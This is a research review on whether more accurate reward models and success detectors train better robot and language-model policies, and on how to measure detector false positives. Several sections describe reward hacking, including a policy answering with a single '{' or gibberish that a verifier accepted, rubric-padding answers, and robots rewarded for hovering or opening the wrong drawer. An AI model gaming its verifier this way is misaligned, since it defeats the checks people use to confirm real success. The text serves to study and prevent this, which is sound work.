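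Lee and colleagues tested whether more accurate reward models produce better policies in Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They fine-tuned a VLM to grade episodes from 1 to 5 and saved copies at different stages of training. They measured the mean absolute error of each copy, and of the original VLM, on held-out episodes from the same simulator. They then used each model as the reward for training policies on three tasks until the policies stopped improving. The correlation between a model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.83, so accuracy accounted for about 69% (0.83²) of the variation in performance. They conclude that testing on a held-out dataset is an effective way to predict how well a reward model will work in training.

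They also trained a real robot arm on two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. In the control runs, a person judged each episode. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human verdict (control) | 75% | 90% |

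RoboReward-8B also had a lower error on RoboRewardBench than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, 0.665 against 0.906. But a benchmark could put two models in the right order by luck half the time, so a third model would have made a stronger test. On the benchmark's 100 episodes from the same kind of arm, GPT-5 mini had an error of 0.53, against 0.77 for RoboReward-8B and 1.00 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. If accuracy on such episodes is the best guide, GPT-5 mini should have trained the best policies of the three, but Lee and colleagues did not train a policy with it.

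Memmel and colleagues' D&A method scores highest on the offline benchmarks they used, and it has also been used to train real robots. It is meant to stop a VLM from assuming the robot did as instructed. The VLM first lists the objects in the scene, then describes the video without seeing the instruction. In a separate step, it writes down what the finished task would look like and scores the description against that.

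The researchers tested D&A on 54 episodes from a two-armed robot, half of them failures. They scored each method by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the method ranks the episodes in the right order and −1 if it reverses them. With Gemini 3 Flash as the VLM, D&A reached 0.67, against 0.56 for Robometer, 0.43 for RoboReward and 0.24 for TOPReward, which uses the probability a VLM gives to the answer "True". With GPT-6 Astra, D&A reached 0.79.

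D&A beat its rivals in three training tests on real robots, apparently using Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers' default, rather than the GPT-6 Astra version that tops the benchmarks. The policy practised against the detector in only one of these tests, in which a robot had to put a piece of fruit in a bowl. With D&A as the reward, the robot's success rate rose from 10% to 100% in about 90 minutes. With TOPReward, it ended at 5%. TOPReward was the only rival in this test and had the lowest benchmark score of all, so the result is weak evidence of how D&A would compare with Robometer.

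In the other two tests, the detectors scored demonstrations that people had already collected, and the policy learned from the scored recordings. This setup is closer to filtering than to using a detector as a reward. D&A beat the other reward models by 15 and 45 percentage points. In one of these tests, imitating all the recordings without any detector was also competitive on success, but D&A was faster, with successful attempts taking 19 seconds on average instead of 29.

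### Telling good detectors from bad ones, and from each other

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) had run a similar study on language models and reached a more cautious conclusion in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same base model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the ground truth while the other nine served as imperfect rewards, which gave 90 pairs.

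For each pair, the researchers measured how often the imperfect reward model agreed with the ground truth about which of two answers was better. They also optimised a policy against each reward, measured both gains by the ground truth, and divided the gain from the imperfect reward by the gain from the ground truth. The correlation between the agreement rate and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.64 for PPO without a KL penalty.

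Wen and colleagues call the relationship between offline accuracy and policy performance weak, and stress that reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different policies. Lee and colleagues call the relationship they found strong. The correlations range from 0.64 to 0.83, so they are closer together than those descriptions suggest.

How widely the detectors' accuracy varied explains much of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues included early checkpoints and a model with no fine-tuning, so their range was probably wide. Suppose the correlation is 0.83 over such a range, but a team is choosing from a shortlist whose accuracy varies half as much. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation within the shortlist is about 0.60. If accuracy varies a quarter as much, it is about 0.35. The same data can therefore show that accuracy matters and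 that it is a poor way to choose between two good detectors.

Wen and colleagues also measured how well it works to choose the most accurate reward model. They ranked the policy trained on that model among all the policies and averaged one divided by its rank. This average is 1 if the policy always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second, and about 0.31 if one of nine policies is picked at random. With PPO it was 0.52, so the choice was better than chance but often missed the best policy.

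Even these figures may be optimistic. All ten reward models started from the same base model and the same examples, so they probably share some mistakes. When one of them is used as the ground truth, a mistake it shares with another model doesn't count as an error.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, test this question on robot policies, using success detectors that vary widely in quality. They trained the policies in a world model, a video generator that predicts what the camera would see after each movement, and used a Qwen3-VL judge to classify each generated episode as a success or failure. They then evaluated the policies in LIBERO, a simulator whose tasks are grouped into suites of ten.

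On about 10,000 recorded episodes per suite, the judge did well on the Object suite and badly on the Goal suite, where it accepted only a quarter of the successes. Wang and colleagues attribute Goal's having the smallest gains from training to this. Success rose by an average of about 10 points on Goal, 14 on Long, 18 on Object and 21 on Spatial across the four world models they tried.

The pattern is less consistent than the averages suggest. In one world model, the smallest gain was on Object, where the imagined video was poor, and in another it was on Long. Policies trained in the simulator with ground-truth rewards gained 13 points on Goal and 32 on Object, so Goal was harder to improve even without detector errors.

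Comparing two judges on the same suite avoids that problem. In the next table, one world model had no data from the suite and the other had one demonstration of each task. Recall is the share of successes that the judge accepts, and the gains are in percentage points.

| Suite and judge | Precision | Recall | Gain, no suite data | Gain, ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, Qwen3-VL | 90.6% | 91.8% | −0.4 | +10.0 |
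| Object, Robometer | 94.3% | 94.8% | +3.6 | +18.4 |
| Goal, Qwen3-VL | 61.1% | 24.5% | +4.6 | +6.0 |
| Goal, Robometer | 27.5% | 8.9% | +9.6 | +1.0 |

On Object, the slightly more accurate judge produced the better policy in both world models. On Goal, Robometer had less than half of Qwen3-VL's precision, yet it produced the better policy in one world model and the worse policy in the other. Each success rate comes from 500 test episodes, so a gap of five percentage points could be due to chance. The offline scores come from recordings of the simulator, but during training the judges scored video generated by the world models, where their error rates may have been different.

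A much worse detector did lead to clearly worse policies. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier for each suite on only ten successful demonstrations. When they used this classifier as the reward, average success fell by 12 points in one world model and by 3 in the other. Almost any offline test on fresh episodes would have ruled out a detector that bad.

### When a more accurate version did worse

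Accuracy may be a better guide among versions of a single model than among different models, though the more accurate version is not always the better reward. Versions of one model probably make the same kinds of mistake and differ mainly in how often, so the one with fewer mistakes should usually be the better reward. This may partly explain the high correlation among Lee and colleagues' checkpoints.

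Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a language model on mathematics problems. The usual verifier is a program that compares the model's answer with the answer key. The answers it accepts are almost always correct, but in the researchers' tests it rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because they were in an unexpected format. The researchers therefore had a small language model recheck the rejected answers.

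Using an off-the-shelf model for the second opinion raised the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks to 57.3%, from 55.0% with the program alone. The researchers then fine-tuned this small model on verification to make it more accurate, and trained a new policy with it. They also tried xVerify-3B, another team's fine-tuned verifier. The table gives each verifier's precision and recall on answers that the program had rejected, and the policy's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

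| Second verifier | Precision | Recall | Did the policy exploit it? | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | No | 15.3% |
| Off-the-shelf model | 0.68 | 0.49 | No | 20.4% |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | Yes | 17.8% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | No | 21.7% |

After about 450 training steps with the fine-tuned verifier, the reward rose sharply. To find out why, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. They had already confirmed that GPT-4o's grades closely matched those of human annotators. The grades showed that the policy was getting much worse. It had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long gibberish, and the verifier accepted these answers. The 17.8% in the table comes from the best checkpoint, before the collapse.

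Fine-tuning alone can't explain this, because xVerify-3B is fine-tuned too. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. xVerify gives its verdict directly, while the other two write out their reasoning first, and Huang and colleagues suggest that a policy can manipulate that reasoning. When they tested the verifiers on several kinds of junk answer, xVerify-3B accepted about 1% or less of each kind, while the other fine-tuned model accepted between 11% and 35%.

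However, the off-the-shelf model also accepted up to a quarter of some kinds of junk, and no policy exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover how to do so. One of the studies in *Checking the Checkers* found that identical runs against the same judge can end differently, so chance may also explain the result.

The least and most accurate verifiers led to good results, while the one in between led to bad results. The accuracy figures come from ordinary solution attempts sampled from a strong language model. These would hardly ever include an answer consisting of "{", so the verifier's tendency to accept such answers had almost no effect on its score.

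### Which episodes the test contains

Lee and colleagues measured accuracy under unusually favourable conditions. Their test episodes came from the same simulator as the training runs, and the simulator supplied exact labels. A team that relies on a public benchmark has neither test episodes from its own training environment nor exact labels.

To make the test differ from the training run, Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase a growing share of the test prompts without changing their meaning. As the share grew, accuracy became a steadily worse predictor of how well policies trained with PPO performed. Its predictive value changed less for best-of-N selection.

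The subject of the prompts also mattered. With best-of-N, results on mathematics had a rank correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.29 with accuracy on chat prompts. With PPO, even accuracy on mathematics prompts barely predicted results on mathematics, with a rank correlation of 0.15. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another in PPO, because the same policy trains on all of them.

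In Wen and colleagues' experiment, testing the reward model on answers from the policy about to be trained, instead of the original mixture of answers from many models, made no consistent difference. The rank correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO.

The quality of the answers mattered more than which model wrote them. The most informative tests compared middling answers with poor ones for best-of-N, and very good answers with middling ones for PPO. PPO changed the policy more, so the policy produced more high-scoring answers, and errors on those answers did more harm. This agrees with Dorner and colleagues' result that heavy selection depends on the strict end of the ROC curve.

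For robots, the initial policy's episodes can still be very informative when one failure dominates. In Memmel and colleagues' fruit task, the initial policy kept picking up an ice-cream cone instead of the banana, so the reward model mainly had to reject that mistake. D&A gave those episodes no reward, while TOPReward scored them about as high as successes. A few recordings of the initial policy would probably have been enough to predict which reward would work.

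The choice of metric can also change which detector looks best. Besides Kendall's τ, Memmel and colleagues report value-order correlation, which is high when a model's scores rise steadily as a video goes on. By that measure, simply asking the VLM for progress scores beat D&A on both benchmarks where they compared the two, by 0.95 to 0.89 and 0.96 to 0.91. But a model that scores every attempt as if it were succeeding will also produce steadily rising scores, so a team that picked its reward by this metric could end up with that bias, which D&A is meant to remove.

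### How long and how hard the policy trains

In Wen and colleagues' study, accuracy predicted the results of best-of-N, the milder optimization method, better than those of PPO. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuned verifier's rewards agreed with GPT-4o's grades for only about the first 450 steps, so a run stopped at step 400 would have given no sign of the later disagreement.

Robot experiments are short by comparison. Lee and colleagues' real arm may have made fewer than a hundred attempts, and Memmel and colleagues' robot trained for an hour and a half. These runs were long enough to show that a policy learns faster from a good reward model than from a bad one, but perhaps too short for a policy to find a rare error in the reward model. Both teams also kept the policy's main network frozen, as in the bowl experiment. This limits the robot to behaviours the network can already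 produce, but those behaviours can still exploit the reward model's errors, as the drawer selectors showed.

The clearest record of how exploitation develops with a weak verifier and with a strong one comes from language models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A verifier decided which criteria the answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

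The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the weak verifier and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. Three frontier models from different companies, not used in training, served as a reference panel. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria the verifier had just started giving credit for and counted how many of those credits all three panel models rejected.

| Verifier and subject | Agreement with panel before training | Wrong credits, share of all verdicts before training | Wrong credits, share of new credits in training |
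|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15 to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

The last two columns have different denominators, so the jump from 10% to 39% isn't all due to training. The trend within the last column is more informative, because there the share of what the policy learned that was wrong grew with the weak verifier and stayed roughly level with the strong one. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same growth against the weak verifier in medicine.

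Results on HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, confirmed that this affected quality. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the better verifier was still improving at the end of training. A comparison at step 200 would have understated how much the better verifier helped.

In this case accuracy was a good guide to exploitation, perhaps because the weak and strong verifiers had the same weaknesses to different degrees. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted by cause more than 53,000 cases where a verifier wrongly gave credit. In some, the answer met only one part of a two-part criterion. In others, the verifier gave credit for something the answer only implied, or for being on the right topic without making the required point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors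 as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, as one would expect of checkpoints of a single model. By contrast, Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier made fewer errors than its base model on ordinary answers but became more likely to accept several kinds of junk answers, and its overall accuracy did not reflect this new weakness.

Two verifiers are too few to show how accurate a verifier must be for exploitation to stop growing. The panel members are also language models, so they may miss some of the same errors as the verifiers. A credit counted as wrong only if all three members rejected it, so the researchers treat their figures as lower bounds.

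### Which outcomes count

Whether a more accurate detector trains a better policy also depends on what "better" includes. The robot studies above counted successes, and Memmel and colleagues also timed them in one test. None of the studies reports whether the remaining failures were of a different kind, or whether the robot did any damage before succeeding.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from before and after training with the strong verifier. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who rated the answers without it preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete, and they mentioned more of the points the rubrics asked for, but they were also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly listed things an answer should contain, so adding claims could earn credit, and false or unnecessary claims often drew no penalty.

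A more accurate verifier would not have fixed this, because it would still have applied the same incomplete rubric. An instruction to a robot can be incomplete in the same way. Given the instruction "open the middle drawer", even a perfectly accurate detector would accept an episode in which the arm also dragged out the upper drawer, as sometimes happened after training with Robometer.

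## What can serve as ground truth when the detector is the thing being tested?

The experiments so far could reveal false positives because each had a second source of labels, such as the positions of the drawers in a simulator. A team training a robot on a new task may have only the detector. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the detector's own verdicts can't make up for this, however many of them the team collects. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the language-model counterpart of training against a success detector.)

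They sort a policy's responses into three groups: correct, falsely accepted and rejected. They also assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, so correct and falsely accepted responses get the same yes-or-no reward.

### When the false share grows

Let s_C, s_F and s_R be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, falsely accepted and rejected responses. Each gradient is a list of numbers, one for every parameter of the policy, showing how strongly a small change in that parameter affects how often the group occurs. Let q be the false share of accepted responses. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, q grows whenever

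(s_F − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q × |s_F − s_C|² > 0.

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour false positives over correct responses. For example, learning to pull harder might make a robot more likely to open the right drawer, but even more likely to open the wrong one. The second term is never negative, because false positives also earn reward and training reinforces them in proportion to their share. The first term can also be negative and cancel the second, which would give the flat false share that Zhang measured in code-writing models.

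If each group is a single outcome with its own parameter, the condition depends only on whether false positives are more common than correct responses. This agrees with the equation Sinha and colleagues derived for equally rewarded outcomes.

Moya and colleagues tested the theory on small simulated decision problems. When 10% of accepted responses were incorrect at the start, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

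They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with only the last two digits right, so copying the hint earned the reward. They first trained the model on equal numbers of correct answers and false positives. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

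### Two worlds with the same training record

Suppose a detector accepts any episode in which the arm opens either the upper or the middle drawer. It makes no false positives if the user is happy with either drawer, but if only the middle drawer counts, it makes one whenever the arm opens only the upper drawer.

If the same training runs in both worlds, with the same initial policy and the same random numbers, the first episode is identical, the detector labels it the same way, and the algorithm makes the same update. The second episode is therefore identical too, and so is every later one. Any program that reads only the training record must give the same answer in both worlds about whether false positives exist, and in one of them that answer will be wrong.

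By a similar argument, Moya and colleagues conclude that no method using the record alone can guarantee fewer false positives without sacrificing correct responses. Suppose only opening the upper drawer counts as success in one world, and only opening the middle drawer does in the other. An update that makes the arm open the upper drawer less often removes successes in the first world and false positives in the second. The conclusion also covers penalties for moving away from the initial policy, because they use no information about which responses are correct.

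The proof assumes that the detector stays fixed during training and that nobody has other information about correctness. It doesn't require the detector to accept every success, although assuming this simplifies the rest of the theory. In practice, people usually have other information. For example, someone who knows that "middle" excludes the upper drawer can label the saved videos by watching them. But with robots, the outcome may depend on something the cameras didn't record, such as whether a plug makes electrical contact.

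### What audits make possible

Moya and colleagues use audits, which are independent labels for accepted responses, to correct training as well as to check it. Their method pushes the policy away from the false positives that audits have found, but leaves out any part of that push that would change how fast acceptance is rising at that moment. Every accepted response is either correct or a false positive, so any probability the correction takes from false positives goes to correct responses.

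The guarantee holds only if audits cover every false positive the policy produces and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward. Partial coverage was enough in the digit task, where the model reached 95.2% correct answers when the researchers audited a random quarter of accepted responses, compared with 97.2% when they audited all of them.

Those audits were always right, because a program could check every digit. A robot team's audits will contain errors, and the kind of error depends on where the labels come from.

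### Simulator state is cheap, but its rules can be wrong

In simulation, the usual ground truth is a hand-written rule that reads object positions directly from the simulator. It takes almost no compute per episode, and it still works when the gripper blocks the camera. But someone has to write a rule that matches the instruction.

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audits the success rules of three robot benchmarks with a tool called SimAudit. A language-model agent compares each task's instruction with the rule's code, predicts situations where the two will disagree, and stages them in the simulator. A separate model that hasn't seen the code then judges from pictures whether the robot has done the task. SimAudit found 61 distinct defects across 142 tasks, and two human annotators confirmed all of them.

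| Benchmark | Defects that accept incomplete work | Defects that reject valid work |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 40 | 21 |

Many of RoboTwin's rules check the last command sent to the gripper instead of the position of its fingers. In one task, the robot gets credit for placing a computer mouse on a stand as soon as the "open" command goes out, while it is still holding the mouse 21 cm above the stand. RoboCasa365 counts a straw lying across the rim of a cup as inside the cup. RoboDojo rejects a figure 8 that the robot has turned upside down, although it looks the same either way.

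Song and colleagues repaired the rules and rescored the same episodes, which changed up to 9.1% of a policy's verdicts. The largest change was on RoboDojo, where 10 of one policy's 110 episodes got a new verdict, and all 10 were valid work that the old rules had rejected. False positives were most common on RoboCasa365, where the repairs cancelled 12.5% of one policy's successes. The policies' ranking stayed the same on all three benchmarks. The RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo figures cover only tasks with known defects, so the effect on a whole benchmark would probably be smaller.

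The effect can be much larger on a single task. One RoboTwin rule counts it as a success when the gripper stops just above a bell without touching it. Repairing the rule cut one policy's success rate on that task from 95% to 20%. A control run that uses the original rule as its reward could teach a policy to hover above the bell.

Human labels suggest that rules can be even less reliable. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu et al., 2026) collected human labels for 6,500 episodes of a single policy on 65 actions in RoboCasa365. The benchmark's rules agreed with those labels only 69% of the time. They accepted 22% of the episodes labeled as failures and rejected 37% of those labeled as successes. The high rejection rate is surprising because SimAudit found only one RoboCasa365 defect that causes rules to reject successes. But one defect can affect many episodes, and SimAudit tested at most four suspected defects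 per task. The annotator may also have applied a looser standard than the people who wrote the rules.

These rates imply that the rules put the policy's success rate at about 46%, while the human labels put it at 58%. The rules erred in the other direction for four other policies, reporting success rates 12 to 40 points higher than PROVE, an automatic judge that Lyu and colleagues built. Human reviewers watched the videos of all 8,677 episodes on which the rules and PROVE disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and agreed with PROVE in 95% of them. In this comparison, the rules and PROVE did rank the policies differently. The error rate of a simulator's rule therefore depends on the policy, as a learned detector's does.

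Labelling saved episodes later can also produce wrong labels. *Faster and Better?* (2026), a manual audit that found 22 bugs in robot benchmarks, describes how RoboCasa could restore a saved scene but score it against a new scene's targets, which could reverse the label.

Auditing a rule before using it as ground truth takes little time or money. SimAudit averaged 18 minutes and $0.78 in model fees per task.

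### People see what the camera shows them

A real robot has no simulator state to read, so researchers usually rely on people to judge success. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and finds that human verdicts come closest to the intended task but cost the most. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers rated the quality of 908 successful attempts over 15 days, with sessions spread out to limit fatigue. At that pace, labelling the 5,040 episodes of one drawer run would take about 12 weeks. Yes-or-no labels would be quicker, but labelling every episode would still be a lot of work.

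Wan and colleagues also note that researchers seldom report how often the human labels are wrong. Lyu and colleagues had a second annotator relabel 1,000 episodes, and the two annotators agreed on 95.4% of them. If they made independent errors at the same rate, each mislabelled about 2.4% of the episodes.

A reviewer who mislabels 2.4% of episodes is accurate enough to expose a detector that accepts a fifth of all failures, but not to measure one that is rarely wrong. Suppose a detector accepts 1,000 episodes and 990 are real successes. The reviewer would mark about 24 of those successes as failures, more than twice the 10 real false positives. The team could correct most of these errors by having a second person check every episode the first reviewer marked as a failure.

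A second reviewer doesn't help when the camera angle hides the outcome, because both people may make the same mistake. Light contact can also be hard to judge from video. In *WAtcher* (2026), people who labelled hazards from video agreed with automatic labels on 95.7% of randomly chosen clips, and most disagreements were about grazing contacts.

Human review is more useful when the reviewer has better evidence than the detector. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, the low camera hid the gap under a cube held just above the tray floor. A camera at another angle might have shown it. Someone standing next to the robot can also move to get a better view or tug on a plug to test it. In ArmnetBench, one of FailBench's sources, an on-site operator scores each attempt, according to Navasardyan and colleagues.

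### Other sensors and physical tests

Images are weakest when contact decides the outcome, as in FailBench's assembly recordings. However, Bedi (2026) found in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* that the robot's joint readings were less informative than images.

Bedi simulated a two-armed robot that passed a cube from one hand to the other or inserted a peg into a socket. For each task, Bedi kept 500 episodes that a simple check of the robot's joints had marked as successes, but 48% of the cube episodes and 32% of the peg episodes had failed. Bedi then trained one classifier on joint velocities and another on the object's position and size in the final image. The table shows the share of false successes that each classifier detected.

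| Task | Joint velocities | Final image |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the cube | 97% | 99% |
| Inserting the peg | 65% | 94% |

The joint figures are also optimistic, because they rely on velocity differences of about one part in a thousand, which the noise in a real robot's sensors would hide. Adding force readings made no measurable difference. But the images were unusually easy to use, since colour alone was enough to pick out the object, and the classifier had trained on labelled episodes of the same task. So the result doesn't show that a VLM judge could tell whether a real peg is fully seated.

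Robot control experiments give indirect evidence that touch and force sensing can supply information that images lack. *ContactDP* (2026) reports that force feedback raised the success rate for inserting connectors from 40–70% to 87–93%. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), adding touch to a robot without a wrist camera raised success at retrieving objects from an opaque bag by 60 percentage points. *TacO* (2026) found that vision alone could not distinguish objects by mass. These signals helped a policy choose its movements, but a team using them as ground truth would still have to show that the signals can separate finished attempts from unfinished ones.

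Testing the result of the task directly is often simpler. In *VecTile* (2026), an attempt to insert a plug counted as a success only if the plug was seated and its indicator light came on within 60 seconds. The light needs electrical contact, so it can expose a plug that only looks seated. A team could also put a scale under a bowl or a switch on a drawer. But such tests cover only what they measure, so a switch on the middle drawer would not detect that the arm had also pulled out the upper one.

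### A stronger model can make the same mistakes

Using a stronger model as the reference is cheaper than paying people, and it works for any task with video. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was tested on the 6,500 episodes from Lyu and colleagues, seeing only the instruction and the last second of each episode. It agreed with the human labels 86% of the time and accepted 14.5% of the failures as successes.

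PROVE did much better by writing down the conditions for success before looking at the outcome. It derives them from the instruction, the starting scene, a picture of the target object and a generated picture of the finished task, then checks them against the real final frames. PROVE agreed with the human labels on 96.8% of episodes using an 8-billion-parameter model and on 96.9% using GPT-6.1 Sol, so the procedure mattered more than the model. Most of its remaining errors involved outcomes that are hard to see, such as whether a kettle had switched on or a refrigerator door had closed completely.

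A reference can match human labels on most episodes and still miss the detector's false positives. If the detector and the reference both label the same kind of failure as a success, comparing them will never reveal the error, even if training makes that failure common.

Models from different companies share many errors, at least on text. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The researchers estimate that the three judges provided only about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Leading models' errors had a correlation of about 0.4 with one another, but only 0.07 with those of weaker open models. A less accurate model of a different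 kind may therefore be a useful addition.

A judge's accuracy also depends on which policy it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. It recommends checking each pair of judge and model against ground truth.

Lyu and colleagues trained robot policies with rewards from PROVE-Lite, a smaller model that had learned from PROVE's labels, and then used PROVE to judge the results. Success reached 54.6% with a yes-or-no reward from PROVE-Lite, compared with 52.0% when the reward came from the simulator's rules. But PROVE-Lite had inherited at least one of PROVE's mistakes, rejecting a valid placement. If it also inherited false positives, PROVE would have overstated the success of a policy that exploited them. Human labels for a sample of the final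 episodes would have tested this.

Wan and colleagues suggest using a panel of verifiers that the policy has never trained against. People can use the panel's rejections to find likely false positives. Its acceptances are weaker evidence, so people or a physical test should check a sample of those as well.

### Choosing a source for each task

The best choice depends mostly on what determines success and whether someone can observe it.

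| Situation | Suitable ground truth | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, with an outcome that a rule can measure | Simulator state | Whether the rule matches the instruction on failures and unusual successes, as well as on demonstrations |
| Real robot, with a visible outcome | People who watch the video without seeing the detector's verdict | Whether the video shows the outcome clearly, if necessary from an extra camera |
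| Real robot, with an outcome that depends on contact, fit or weight | A physical test or a person beside the robot | Whether the test covers everything in the instruction |
| More episodes than people can label | A different model, with human or physical labels for a sample | Whether the model accepts the same failures as the detector |

A team that uses its ground truth to correct training, as Moya and colleagues do with audits, needs a separate source of ground truth to measure the result. If the audits come from people watching video, the policy may learn to fail in ways that both those people and the detector mistake for success. A physical test or an inspection beside the robot could reveal these failures, but more review of the same video would not.

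## How can false positives be measured while a policy trains against the detector?

Once a team has a source of ground truth, it can measure the detector's errors on episodes from policies training against that detector. This closed-loop measurement requires several training runs, saved copies of each policy, and at most a few hundred labels per copy. Among robot studies, the drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues come closest to the full design.

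### Setting up the training runs

The detector's weights, prompt, threshold and camera position should stay fixed while the policy trains. Otherwise a change in the error rate could come from either the detector or the policy. *PAKT* (2026) describes a simple case in which a classifier stayed unchanged while a robot learned insertion tasks. Before training the robot, the researchers trained the classifier on about 3,000 negative and 1,500 positive images per task, including half-finished insertions that look like successes.

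Some teams keep updating the detector while the policy trains. In *EvoHIL* (2026), a person confirms real successes during training, and the classifier learns from those confirmations. A team with such a system can save the detector along with each copy of the policy, then score the same episodes with the current detector and the original one. Any difference in the results comes from changes to the detector.

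Each run also needs a control run with ground truth as the reward. The frozen detector scores the control run's episodes without influencing training. A false-positive rate can rise without any exploitation, as it did in the experiment by Guan and colleagues, so only a rise beyond the control run's is evidence of exploitation.

One run per reward is too few, because repeats of the same run can end very differently. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) reports an experiment that trained a tiny language model on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers each. This was small enough to calculate the probability of every answer at every training step, and so to track false positives exactly. The verifier accepted the right answer to each problem and one chosen wrong answer. When that wrong answer was the same for all 64 problems, it made up about 13% of accepted answers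 before training, averaged over the problems. After training, the figure ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs that differed only in their random seed.

If a policy discovers an exploit in half of all training runs, the chance that none of three runs will reveal it is one in eight. If it discovers the exploit in one run in five, that chance rises to about half.

Using more than one initial policy also matters, because the initial policy determines which failures training can build on. Luo and colleagues trained two initial policies against Robometer, and wrong-object failures increased much more with one than with the other.

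A team also has to decide when to save copies of the policy, called checkpoints. Saving after a fixed number of steps makes runs hard to compare, because some rewards change a policy faster than others. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes going through the checkpoints in order and selecting the next one whose reward exceeds that of the last selected one by a set amount. In one environment, this gave five to seven intermediate checkpoints per run. But this rule selects nothing while the reward is flat, even if the policy is still changing, so it helps to select checkpoints at set KL distances as well. The KL distance between two policies can be calculated from their action probabilities alone, because both policies act in the same physical world and the world's part in an episode's probability cancels out.

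Evaluating intermediate checkpoints can reveal a change of direction that comparing only the start and end of training would miss. In one of the simulations by Moya and colleagues, for example, correctness rose and later fell.

### From 150 labels to a false-positive rate

Suppose a policy runs 1,000 episodes at one checkpoint and the detector accepts 600 of them. The team labels a random 100 of the accepted episodes and a random 50 of the rejected ones. Of the labeled episodes, 30 of the 100 accepted ones are failures and 5 of the 50 rejected ones are successes.

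If 30% of the labelled accepted episodes and 90% of the labelled rejected episodes are failures, then about 180 of all 600 accepted episodes and 360 of all 400 rejected episodes failed. The detector therefore accepted about 180 of 540 failures, a false-positive rate of 33%. The policy's true success rate is about 46%, since about 420 accepted and 40 rejected episodes succeeded, but the detector accepted 60% of episodes.

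In general, let A and R be the numbers of accepted and rejected episodes, a the share of labelled accepted episodes that failed, and b the share of labelled rejected episodes that succeeded. The estimated false-positive rate is

f = Aa / (Aa + R(1 − b)).

The 150 labelled episodes contain 75 failures, of which the detector accepted 30, so pooling the labels gives a false positive rate of 40%. This is too high because the team labelled one in six accepted episodes but only one in eight rejected ones.

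The formula also requires random samples within each group. Labels for only the highest-scoring states, like those Singh and colleagues collected, help correct the detector's errors but would overstate how common those errors are, so they shouldn't be included in the estimate. For a detector that returns graded scores, a team can divide the episodes into score bands, label a random sample from each, and scale up the results for each band in the same way.

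Suppose the detector had accepted 250 of 1,000 episodes from the initial policy. Of 100 accepted episodes that were labelled, 20 were failures, and of 50 rejected episodes that were labelled, 2 were successes. The table shows how the numbers change between the two checkpoints, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Initial policy | Later checkpoint | Needs labels on rejected episodes? |
|---|---|---|---|
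| False share of accepted episodes | 20% (13–29) | 30% (22–40) | No |
| Accepted failures, as a share of all episodes | 5% (3–8) | 18% (13–24) | No |
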